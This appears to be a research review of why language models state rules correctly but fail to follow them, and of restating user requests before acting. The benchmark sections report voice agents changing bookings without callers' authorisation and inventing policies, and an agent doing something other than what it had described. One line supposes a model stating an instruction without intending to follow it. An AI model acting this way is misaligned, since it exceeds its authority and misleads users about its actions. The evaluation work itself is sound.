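A correct rule was also followed by a correct grid much less often when the puzzles came as images. After stating the intended rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid 95 percent of the time for text puzzles and 19 percent of the time for image puzzles. Even for the same model, then, the chance that a correct statement is followed by success depends on how hard the rule is to carry out in that format.

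These gains probably overstate what a check made in advance would achieve, because the models gave the rule and the grid in one response and might have settled on a different rule in a separate run. When Beger and colleagues ran the three models three times on 48 test grids, the rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55 percent of the grids.

### Definitions and their use

Models can easily define familiar concepts, which doesn't require them to find a rule as instruction induction does. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can also use the concepts they define. When a model can define a concept but not use it, they call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

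Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definition served as the keystone, the study's term for a test that only a person who understands the concept can pass. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 percent were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example fitted the concept, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it fitted or no longer fitted. The potemkin rate measures how often a model that had defined a concept correctly got these tasks wrong. It was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

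The 0.55 for judging examples means that the models got about 27.5 percent of these judgements wrong. A guess between yes and no is right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 the level of guessing. Given a correct definition, the models therefore succeeded about 72.5 percent of the time at judging examples and 60 percent of the time at producing or editing them. Individual models varied a good deal, with Claude 3.5 failing to produce a suitable example 23 percent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 percent.

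The potemkin rate gives only one of the three figures needed to evaluate a check, because it excludes cases where the definition was wrong. But as in ICLWorld, nearly everything passed the check. Only 5.8 percent of the definitions were wrong, so if every concept counts equally, seeing a correct definition could have raised the estimate of how well a model judges examples by at most about four points.

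In case a single definition was too short a test, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a longer one that also required several correct judgements of examples, then checked whether the model got ten more judgements right. Lengthening the test improved results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time, independently on each question, would meet it only about 35 percent of the time.

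They also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. Each model produced an example or a counterexample and later had to say which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time on average, but the rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

In another test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded their own answers, some of which they had made wrong on purpose. On average, about 31 percent of their grades were wrong. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. o3-mini did no better than average on this test, with an error rate of 33 percent, so a model can be very consistent about its own examples and still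 grade its own answers poorly.

### Objections to the potemkin result

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the idea of a keystone. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding, so a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. The post also criticises the study for having no human baseline. This is the most serious objection, because the central claim is a comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the same tasks and count the errors.

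The post's other complaints are weaker. It mocks the use of 40 posts from a Reddit forum, labelled by behavioural scientists hired online, as material on psychological biases. The labels may well be debatable, but this affects only one of the three subject areas. The post also accuses the researchers of doubling the error rates to make them look worse, and halves all the figures to correct for this. This overcorrects, because the researchers doubled only the rates for tasks with a 50 percent chance of guessing right, which here means judging examples. The models did fail to produce or edit examples about 40 percent of the time, not 20.

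Even with its lower figures, the post concludes that people would probably do better and treats the result as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems fair for the models in the study, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much stronger and may make far fewer errors on these tasks. The agents in ICLWorld still show a gap between knowing and doing in late 2026, but on long computer jobs and robot manipulation, which are much harder to carry out than judging whether two words rhyme.

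### People who know a rule and do not follow it

People sometimes show the same gap. *Binet's Error* describes an experiment by the psychologist John Duncan in which pairs of letters and digits flash past, and participants have to report the letters from one side, ignore the digits and change sides when a certain cue appears. Testers check that the participants understand and remember these instructions, yet some fail to follow them, often by missing the change of side. Psychologists call this goal neglect, which *Inattention and task switching performance* describes as a failure to follow instructions that a person has understood and not forgotten. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, report that it depends on how complex the instructions are as a whole, not on how much a person has to do at any moment, and that people with lower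 fluid intelligence are more prone to it. Young children have a similar difficulty in a task associated with the psychologist Philip Zelazo, in which they sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then have to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, only 25 percent of three-year-olds made the switch, compared with about two thirds of five-year-olds. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, found that 70 percent of preschoolers kept using the original rule even a month later, although the researchers told them explicitly what to do. Duncan's adults are the closer parallel to an agent that identifies a rule correctly and then fails to carry it out, because being able to state a rule is stronger evidence of knowing it than having heard it.

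## Why statement and performance come apart

A model that states a rule correctly and then breaks it may know the rule but make mistakes when applying it, or it may produce its statements and its answers by partly separate internal processes. A model may also learn to act on a rule before it can report it. In either case, the mismatch between statement and performance may instead come from a faulty test. Each explanation predicts the result of a particular change to the experiment.

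| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Limited execution | Supply the true rule, then shorten the task | Errors persist with the true rule but become rarer as the task gets shorter |
| Separate internal routes | Insert the model's internal representation of a task into another prompt | The model's answers change but its description of the task doesn't, or the reverse |
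| Reports learned late | Test one model at several points in its training | Good performance appears first and accurate reports later |
| Measurement error | Check that the examples fit only one rule, and regrade some answers by hand | Much of the gap disappears |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A model might also state an instruction correctly without intending to follow it.

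### Mistakes in carrying out a known rule

Liu and colleagues removed the need to infer their hidden yes-or-no rules by supplying the true rule, but accuracy was still only 64 percent in the worst case. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also supplied the rule, and varied the length of the input as well. Llama 3.1 70B had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt also told it to assume the statement was true, read from left to right and switch to false at the first counterexample. This procedure helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A longer sequence adds steps to the procedure without making it harder to understand, so the model probably failed to carry it out.

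Small error rates compound over many steps, so a model can state a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 10 steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more complicated rules. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and the Chomsky hierarchy ranks these languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them. At the lowest level, the machine only has to track which of a few states it is in. Higher levels require more memory, and a machine at the top level can run any algorithm.

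In one of the 115 tasks, the prompt lists the transitions of a machine that recognises palindromes. For example, when the machine reads "a" in state q0, it might write "X", move right and enter state q1. The model has to simulate the machine on the input "abba" and report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of each kind the machine leaves. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

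OpenAI's o3 did best, with 27.8 percent of its answers fully correct, although it got 56.3 percent of the individual parts right. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs got longer. It also tended to fall at higher levels of the hierarchy, though not always steadily. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 33.3 percent at the lowest level to 7.1 percent at the second highest, then rose to 13.0 percent at the highest.

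To find out why the models failed, Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 score wrong answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores ranged from 3.65 to 4.38 for interpreting the terminology, such as states and acceptance conditions, and from 2.96 to 3.98 for applying the transitions. All seven models scored lower on applying the transitions, by about half a point on average. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the rules but fail to execute them.

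These scores only weakly support that conclusion. The judge rated only wrong answers, which would be expected to contain misapplied transitions. It was also one of the seven models being rated, and it had solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks. The models never stated the rules separately, so the judge had to infer their understanding from their working.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence. When Dong and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.1 answer each task 32 times and counted a task as solved if any answer was right, its score rose from 12.5 to 39.1 percent. Some answers may be easy to guess, but a model that had misread the rules would seldom get every part of an answer right by luck. DeepSeek could evidently follow the rules on many tasks, but not reliably. As another control, researchers could have the model write a program from the same description. Ordinary programs solve these tasks in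 under a millisecond, and a model that can write a correct one has understood the rules, even if it makes mistakes when applying them itself.

### Too many requirements at once

A task can also be hard to execute because it has many requirements. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with between one and twelve requirements, such as an exact number of sentences or a letter to avoid, and used programs to check each requirement. With eight requirements, the models met 40.7 percent of them on average, but they met all eight in only 5.7 percent of responses. The share of responses that met every requirement fell below half at three or fewer requirements for 12 of the 15 models, and at seven for GPT-5.5, which did best.

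Vasileva found that failing one requirement was only weakly related to failing another, so the chance of meeting them all is roughly the product of the separate chances. A model that meets each of eight requirements 90 percent of the time would meet all eight about 43 percent of the time. But the product predicts the overall averages poorly. Raising 40.7 percent to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 percent, far below the observed 5.7 percent, partly because the average combines strong and weak models.

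Vasileva separates understanding from execution by comparing partial credit with full success. A response with 48 words instead of the required 50 gets 0.96 in partial credit but fails the requirement. The comprehension-maintenance gap is the average partial score minus the share of full successes. For the requirement that no word appear twice, the partial score was 78.6 percent and the success rate was 28.4 percent, a gap of about 50 points. For the requirement to reproduce a set of objects and relations as JSON, the gap was 0.2 points. Performance generally fell more on requirements with larger gaps as Vasileva added other requirements.

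But partial credit doesn't directly measure comprehension. A writer who had never seen the rule against repeating words would still use many words only once, and almost any text consists mostly of letters other than the forbidden one. Scoring responses written without the requirement would show how much credit a model gets by default.

If models failed because they had overlooked or misread a requirement, writing a plan first should help. Vasileva had three models write a plan before responding and compared the results with those from a control prompt of the same length. Planning brought no consistent benefit, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it.

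Giving models several attempts helped, but less than it would have if their mistakes were random. For three models given five attempts at each prompt, independent attempts would have raised the rate of complete success by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest gains were 22 to 24. A model's five responses to a prompt were almost always different, yet they tended to fail together. Some combinations of requirements therefore seem to be consistently too hard for a particular model.

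In one case, Claude 4.7 Opus clearly understood a requirement but failed to meet it. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. The model drafted sentences, counted the words, noticed errors and revised. Its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one.

Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order. Its counts were 13, 14, 27, 57, 27, 14 and 13, which form a palindrome. The answer was valid because the prompt didn't require the sentences to be different. Vasileva describes it as a mechanical shortcut that avoids explicit reasoning. However, the copies satisfy the requirement only in reverse order, so Llama may have understood the pattern as well as Claude did and found an easier way to produce it, though we can't tell from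 the response alone.

A limited ability to carry out a rule could also explain why the agents that Liu and colleagues tested in ICLWorld usually identified the rule but then failed to apply it, especially with a robot. It doesn't explain the opposite case, in which a model predicts well but states the rule badly.

### Separate internal routes

A model might use one internal process to perform a task and a partly different one to describe it. Researchers can look for evidence of this by finding the parts of the model that carry information about a task. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues combined the outputs of a few heads into a function vector, a list of numbers that can make the model perform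 a task. The method has four steps:

1. They run the model on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "Japan" with "Tokyo" and "Chile" with "Santiago", and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers so that the demonstrations no longer show the task. Then they replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. They repeat this for every head.
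3. They select the heads with the largest effects across many tasks. For each task, the sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector.
4. They add the vector to the model's internal state while it processes another prompt.

If the vector works, a model given only "Egypt", with no demonstrations or instruction, answers "Cairo". Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed a related method, task vectors, in 2023. They copy the model's whole internal state at one layer, at the end of a prompt with demonstrations, and use it to replace the state at the same point in a prompt without any. This too can make the model perform the demonstrated task on a new input.

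Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended function vectors to written instructions. They had Llama 3.1 405B induce instructions from demonstrations and kept the five that worked best for each task. In place of shuffled demonstrations, they used texts that gave no information about the task, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

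In Llama models, instructions and demonstrations rely on overlapping but mostly different attention heads, which suggests that they don't produce the same representation. Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for each and found seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would usually share none.

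Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. The comparison of heads may also miss some of the overlap. Individual heads had weaker effects for instructions, perhaps because the model spreads this information over more heads than the 20 listed. Davidson and colleagues tested small models on simple tasks, and they note that they cannot prove that no common representation exists.

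Even the format of the demonstrations can change the function vector. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open-ended examples in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended examples were nearly unrelated to those from multiple-choice questions.

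They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar when the relation was the same, even if the format differed. The sum of these heads' outputs is a concept vector. In all four models, none of the five heads that best tracked the relation were among the five with the largest effect on answers.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym pairs with translations into French in a prompt ending with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" 2 percent. An antonym function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. A function vector from French examples raised the probability of French antonyms instead, and one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised that of an opening bracket. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points for all three kinds of examples,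 but they generally had smaller effects than function vectors that matched the format.

A model can therefore contain a fairly general representation of a relation that is not the main cause of its answers. The experiments measured only answers, so they do not show whether the model uses this representation to describe the relation. They lacked a control that inserts each vector into a prompt asking the model to name the task. If the function vector made the model produce antonyms without naming the relation, and the concept vector made it name the relation without producing many antonyms, that would be strong evidence of separate routes for answering and describing. If one vector did both equally well, the routes would be at least partly shared.

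### Reports that come later in training

Separate routes could also start to share information as training continues. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using invented preferences like those Plunkett and colleagues had taught GPT-4o. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, but never to report how much weight each character gave to each attribute.

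Decision performance is the correlation between the true weights and the weights estimated from a model's choices. Faithfulness is the correlation between those estimated weights and the weights the model reports in a separate conversation that doesn't include its earlier choices.

The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. Early in training, its decision performance was 0.82 but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later in the same training, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

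Atkinson and colleagues think the location of the learned preferences explains the delay. Training changed the model through small adapters in every layer, and removing them layer by layer suggested that the preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the faithful version. The model's existing processes for turning knowledge into words may be able to use information that appears in an earlier layer, but not information that appears after they have run.

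They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. After training in every layer, the model chose well but reported badly. Its reports were much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers left faithfulness near or below zero, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters.

They also tested whether choosing and reporting share computation. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of the early version of the large model and an identical one on top of the later version. Both adapters in a pair made good choices, but only the one on the later version gave faithful reports. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and how much to reports. The similarity between these two patterns (1 would mean identical) averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters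 and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

An intervention by Atkinson and colleagues supported this result. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

But all the faithful adapters used the later version of the model, so some other result of longer training could have contributed to the difference. Within the early version, characters with more shared computation also had more faithful reports, but the correlation was only about 0.20. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method isn't a reliable way to tell whether a particular model's report is faithful.

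The delay isn't universal either. In Google's Gemma 4, either performance and faithfulness rose together or faithfulness stayed low. When Atkinson and colleagues trained every layer of the smaller Qwen3 models, the models learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become faithful. When they let the large Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. The model may therefore have had some access to its preferences early in training but needed intermediate steps to report them.

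These experiments connect a model's information about a rule to both its choices and its reports, so they show more than that the information is present. Agarwal's ingredient probes could not do this, because the type of dish might have explained what they detected.

### Errors in the test

Ambiguous examples can create a gap between statement and performance where none exists. A tester can control for this by working out which answers the evidence supports. *SILICA* (2026) does so for invented languages. If H is the set of allowed languages that fit all the examples, and f(h, q) is the answer to question q in language h, the supported answers are

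A(q) = {f(h, q) : h in H}.

The model should answer if A(q) contains only one answer and abstain if it contains several, because the examples alone don't determine which of them is right.

The demonstration "The coffee is too hot" fits two rules, "words containing T" and "three-letter words". Both rules give "The, hot, tea" for the input "The hot tea", so a model can answer with certainty without knowing which rule is right. But the rules disagree on "My dog ate it", so the model should abstain. A model would score perfectly on a test made up of inputs like "The hot tea" while still being unsure which rule to state. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not explicitly checked for this problem.

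The instructions can also be ambiguous. The palindrome machine in Dong and colleagues' example has two transitions for reading "a" in state q1. In one, the machine keeps moving right, and in the other, it marks the letter and turns back. Comments beside the transitions suggest when each applies, but the checking program uses extra information, such as the direction of earlier moves, to choose between them. A model could understand every transition and still report a number of steps different from the program's.

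Even simple grading programs can also make mistakes. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures from an earlier version of the benchmark and found problems with 5,733 of them, about 10 percent. The most common problem was a note after the main text. A model would write a whole essay without the letter "j" and then add that it had avoided the letter "j", so a correct statement of the rule caused the recorded failure. Such notes accounted for 78 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures to avoid a letter. Vasileva later had models mark their final answers with tags so that the program could ignore notes outside them.

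Other errors came from the tasks and the answer format. Of 189 logic puzzles in the earlier version, 106 had more than one valid solution, but the program accepted only one. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second. Some checks were too lenient. Of the responses that passed a check for code blocks, 82.4 percent contained empty blocks.

Correct answers wrongly recorded as failures look like limited execution, because the model seems to have understood the task and then failed at it. Testers can find many of these errors by running known correct answers through the grader and reading a sample of the failures. In a later check of ordering puzzles, about 27 percent of the sampled failures were correct answers that the grader could not read. Vasileva did not correct this in the final results, so the models' scores on these puzzles are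 too low.

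## Restating a user's request before acting

In everyday use there is no answer key, and the user is best placed to check a model's statement. With restatement, the user can do this before the model acts. The model responds to a request by describing what it is going to do, and the user compares this with what they meant. The model goes ahead if the two match; otherwise the user corrects it and it tries again. In a benchmark, a second model can do the comparing. The restatement also stays in the conversation, unlike the separate-branch answers in ICLWorld, so a correction can change what the model does next.

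Restating a request can reveal errors the model has already made by that point. If a phone agent hears "fifteen" as "fifty", reading the number back exposes the mistake. If the agent has picked last year's contract when the user meant this year's, naming the file will show it. If the model has assumed something the user never said, such as that an email should go out today, the restatement will reveal this only if it includes the assumption.

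A restatement can't reveal problems that arise later. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent has to go back to the user partway through because it finds that a shirt isn't available in the right size or that a price has gone up. A correct restatement also doesn't guarantee correct execution, as GPT-6 Astra's results in ICLWorld showed. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people each tried five tasks with an agent, and the agent's most common error was doing something other than what it had described.

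### Read-back and teach-back

Aviation and medicine both use restatement. In read-back, a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction over the radio, and the controller listens for differences and corrects them. In teach-back, a doctor or nurse asks a patient to explain in their own words what they will do at home, and explains again if the patient has misunderstood.

Read-back keeps the original wording because the main danger is a misheard number or name, and an exact repetition makes an error easy to hear. In teach-back, patients explain the instruction in their own words, because they could repeat it without understanding it. A patient told to take two tablets twice a day may repeat those words and still believe the daily total is two. If the patient says "one in the morning and one at night", the nurse can hear the mistake.

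Both checks depend on the listener. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the controller's part. They constructed 1,000 read-backs from recorded exchanges. Of these, 700 had an error, such as a wrong altitude, two swapped digits in an aircraft's call sign or a missing instruction. The other 300 were correct, although some contained filler words or an unusual number format.

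Given only a description of the task, six models had accuracies between 70.6 and 79.4 percent. The best did only modestly better than a model that rejected every read-back, which would be right 70 percent of the time. Adding aviation rules and worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 77.4 to 89.6 percent. Extra training on similar constructed errors brought three small models to between 93.0 and 94.6 percent.

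The models also had to rate how dangerous each error was. Given only the task description, GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 45.9 percent of all read-backs. Omitted conditions were harder to catch than wrong values. If a pilot is told to climb to a certain altitude before reaching a point called ALPHA and repeats only the altitude, every word of the read-back is correct, so the listener has to notice that the condition is missing.

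These figures measure how well models detect planted errors. They don't measure how often pilots make such errors or how many a human controller would miss, because Chang and colleagues included equal numbers of each type instead of matching real traffic.

### Read-back by voice agents

A voice agent, like a pilot, can mishear an instruction. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare staffing and computer support. A program played the caller, and both sides spoke aloud. Seven of the agents were chains of separate parts, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the reply.

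Across these seven agents, accuracy in transcribing names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task success. Agents that correctly transcribed less than 70 percent of these items completed 37 percent of their tasks, compared with 60 percent for the others. Transcription doesn't fully explain success, since two agents with the same recogniser but different language models completed 61 and 47 percent. Still, many errors arose before the language model received the text, and reading a value back to the user is a direct way to find them.

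The benchmark uses a model to judge whether an agent stayed faithful to its instructions and to what the caller told it. If the agent skips a read-back but saves a value that matches the transcript, this counts as a minor fault. It counts as a major fault if there were signs of mishearing, such as the caller rejecting an earlier read-back or two versions of the same code appearing in the transcript. This holds even if the agent saves the latest version.

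This rule is lenient where read-back would help most. If a caller says "Kin" and the transcript has "Kim" throughout, nothing in the transcript looks wrong, and only reading the name back could reveal the error. The judge doesn't penalize the language model for this because the model had no access to the audio. But the benchmark also compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a wrong name in the database still counts against the agent as a whole.

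Agents sometimes have to confirm an action as well as a value. The airline's instructions require the agent to explain any fees and get the caller's agreement before changing a booking, and a summary afterwards doesn't count. The judge found at least one policy breach in 61 percent of conversations. Making changes without the caller's explicit authorisation was a common breach, but that figure also includes others, such as inventing a policy.

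Speaking a value aloud can introduce an error. One agent had the confirmation code ZKLX8E and read it out as ZKLXIE. A caller who knows the code may then "correct" a value the agent already had right, and a caller hearing it for the first time can't detect the error.

EVA-Bench doesn't separately measure how many errors read-back prevents. Its scores may also overstate how well read-back would work with real callers, because Bogavelli and colleagues instructed the simulated callers to correct any wrong detail immediately. A real caller may be distracted or assume the agent has the details right.

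### Clarifying instructions for computer-use agents

For agents that operate a computer, the more common problem is a request that leaves something out. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote the instructions of the desktop benchmark OSWorld to state what counted as success. They ran each task three times with each version of the instructions. In two further conditions, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times, with or without feedback about what it had misunderstood. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

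| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without specific feedback | Retries with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 64.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 62.3 | 72.7 |

Clarification helped all three models. It also made GPT-5 more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. But the clarifications came from the program that marks the tasks, so the results show what an agent could gain by learning everything relevant in advance. An agent that questions a user would probably learn less. GPT-5 still failed in about a third of runs with clarification, and understanding the request better might not have prevented most of those failures.

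Specific feedback after a failure worked better than clarification beforehand, and extra attempts explain only part of the difference. Kimi gained 11.5 points from retries alone and another 10.4 from the feedback. Some ambiguities may be hard to spot until an agent has acted on the wrong reading. For actions the user can undo, it may work better to let the agent try and then correct it than to have a long discussion first. This isn't an option if the task is to delete files or send money.

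Asking helps more when the request is very vague. In *AmbiBench* (2026), which tests agents on phones, an agent that could not ask questions completed 65.2 percent of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Some agents that completed none of the ambiguous tasks still scored well on measures of partial completion, because they guessed some of the requirements from general knowledge. A weaker agent that could ask questions completed 26.2 percent of tasks with incomplete instructions, more than stronger agents that couldn't ask.

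An agent can also complete a task by guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents use images from a person's point of view to work out which item the person means, then select it on a website. Four agents succeeded in 78 of 112 runs that called for clarification. The researchers then checked each success to see whether the agent had received an answer or had enough evidence before it chose, or had guessed among several plausible items.

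### Why repeating the user's words proves little

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old drafts" in a folder. "Old" could mean drafts that nobody has edited for six months, or drafts that have a newer version. The agent replies, "I'll remove the outdated drafts from your folder." This is fluent and accurate, but "outdated" is ambiguous in the same way as "old", so the user will probably approve it whichever reading the agent has in mind.

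A short calculation shows how much an approval is worth. Let p be the probability that the agent has the right reading. Let a be the probability that the user approves the restatement when the reading is right, and m the probability that the user approves it when the reading is wrong. After an approval, the probability that the reading is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)m).

If the restatement only echoes the request, the user is as likely to approve it when the agent has misunderstood as when it has understood, so a equals m and the probability stays at p after an approval. Suppose instead that p is 70 percent and the agent says, "I'll delete every draft you haven't edited for six months." If the user approves this 98 percent of the time when it is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong, an approval raises the probability from 70 to about 96 percent.

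Repeating a user's words can still be useful when the agent may have misheard them. If the user says "fifteen" and the agent asks "Fifty, is that right?", the user can correct it. In text, the agent already has the exact words, so repeating them rules out almost no misunderstandings.

### Testing the readings on particular cases

Instead of describing the rule, the agent can predict what will happen to particular files. As with demonstrations, only cases on which the readings differ are informative. A two-year-old draft with a newer version is "old" in both senses, so it reveals nothing, but these two files do separate the readings:

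| What the user means by "old" | Speech last edited two years ago, no newer version | Report edited yesterday, newer version from today |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited it for six months | Delete | Keep |
| It has a newer version | Keep | Delete |
| Either of these | Delete | Delete |
| Both of these | Keep | Keep |

Either file alone would separate the first two readings. The user's answers about both files distinguish all four, including two that the agent may not have considered. Other questions, such as whether "delete" means moving a file to the bin or erasing it permanently, each need a separate case.

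The agent can also say what would count as a mistake. Saying "It would be wrong to delete a draft that has no newer version" commits the agent to one reading as clearly as a prediction does. This form may be especially useful for conditions, which are easy to drop from a summary. For example, a pilot told to climb only after passing a certain point could say that climbing earlier would break the instruction, which would be hard to say without remembering the condition. None of the benchmarks above tests this form directly.

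### Writing the request as a test

The strictest restatement is one that a computer can run. For the first reading of "old", it could be

delete(d) = last_edited(d) < today − 180 days.

This settles the meaning of "old" and shows the user a number, 180, that the agent had to invent. A user who doesn't read code can ask for a list of the files that meet the condition before the agent deletes any.

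In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models restate rules in this way. They gave Qwen2.5 models of four sizes a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time, listed all the words that fitted, or wrote the rule as code. The F1 score, which is 1 when a model accepts all the right words and no others, was 0.60 to 0.77 for judging, 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, and about 0.99 for code. For the drafts, this suggests that the agent should write the condition and let a program find the files instead of listing them itself.

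But these models already had the exact rule, and they did much worse when they had to work out the expected behaviour from a prose description and a few examples. Chen and colleagues had them write tests for 164 programming problems, then ran the tests on 1,560 correct solutions and 904 wrong ones. The tests rejected at least 94 percent of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct ones. When the same models judged whether individual solutions were correct, their F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.90.

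Most of the failures came from wrong expected outputs. In a separate run with the 14-billion-parameter model, 70 percent of its sets of tests ran properly but contained such errors. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of a program known to be correct, the share of sets that accepted that program rose from 21 to 69 percent, and the repaired sets still rejected about 95 percent of the wrong solutions. The model had chosen inputs that exposed wrong solutions but had miscalculated the answers. The sets that still failed included a requirement the description never mentioned, that a program should raise an error for certain inputs.

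A request like "delete the old drafts" is much closer to a prose description than to a given rule. The result therefore suggests that the agent should pick the revealing cases and the user should supply the answers. The agent would show the user the two-year-old speech and yesterday's report, and ask what should happen to each. The user's answers take the place of the correct program's outputs, and the agent can write a condition that fits them.

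These experiments used models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned, the difference between judging words and listing them fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning helped less with tests for programs. It reduced the difference between judging solutions and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus, but didn't reduce it for GPT-5.1.

### The costs of checking

Questions take up the user's time, and poor ones waste it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model that could question a simulated customer whenever a shopping or airline agent seemed to lack information. The agent completed an average of 15.4 percent of its tasks without questions, and 14.9 percent when the small model was untrained and asked 4.2 questions per task.

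They then trained the questioner with a reward based on how much each answer raised the model's estimate of the probability of the customer's true goal. The simulated customer gave away details only if the question was specific, so a vague request for more information brought little reward. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8 percent. Training on a judge's opinion of the questions instead led to a success rate of 13.2 percent, so questions that look good are not necessarily informative. The agent did better with fewer questions, though the gain from better questions was small and most tasks still failed. By the same reasoning, the agent can skip restating a request if all the plausible readings lead to the same action.

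The confirmation step itself can also fail. For five of the seven chained agents in EVA-Bench, the caller had just given a reply of fewer than five words in more than half of the conversations where the agent stopped responding. Many of these replies were confirmations that the agent's check required, such as "Yes, that's correct".

A more serious problem is false reassurance. The earlier calculation assumed the user would approve a wrong restatement only 10 percent of the time. If the user skims it and approves 60 percent of the wrong ones, an approval raises the probability of a correct reading from 70 to only 79 percent. The user may still feel they have checked, and so may watch the agent less closely. Longer restatements can make this worse because they contain more details to skim.

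People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. In *When Should Users Check?*, participants compared the agent's final result with what they wanted in all 40 trials, and then looked for the cause of a problem in 35. Some missed the step where the agent first went wrong, because it had kept going and they expected it to correct itself. The same could happen with a restatement if a user notices something odd and assumes the agent will correct it.

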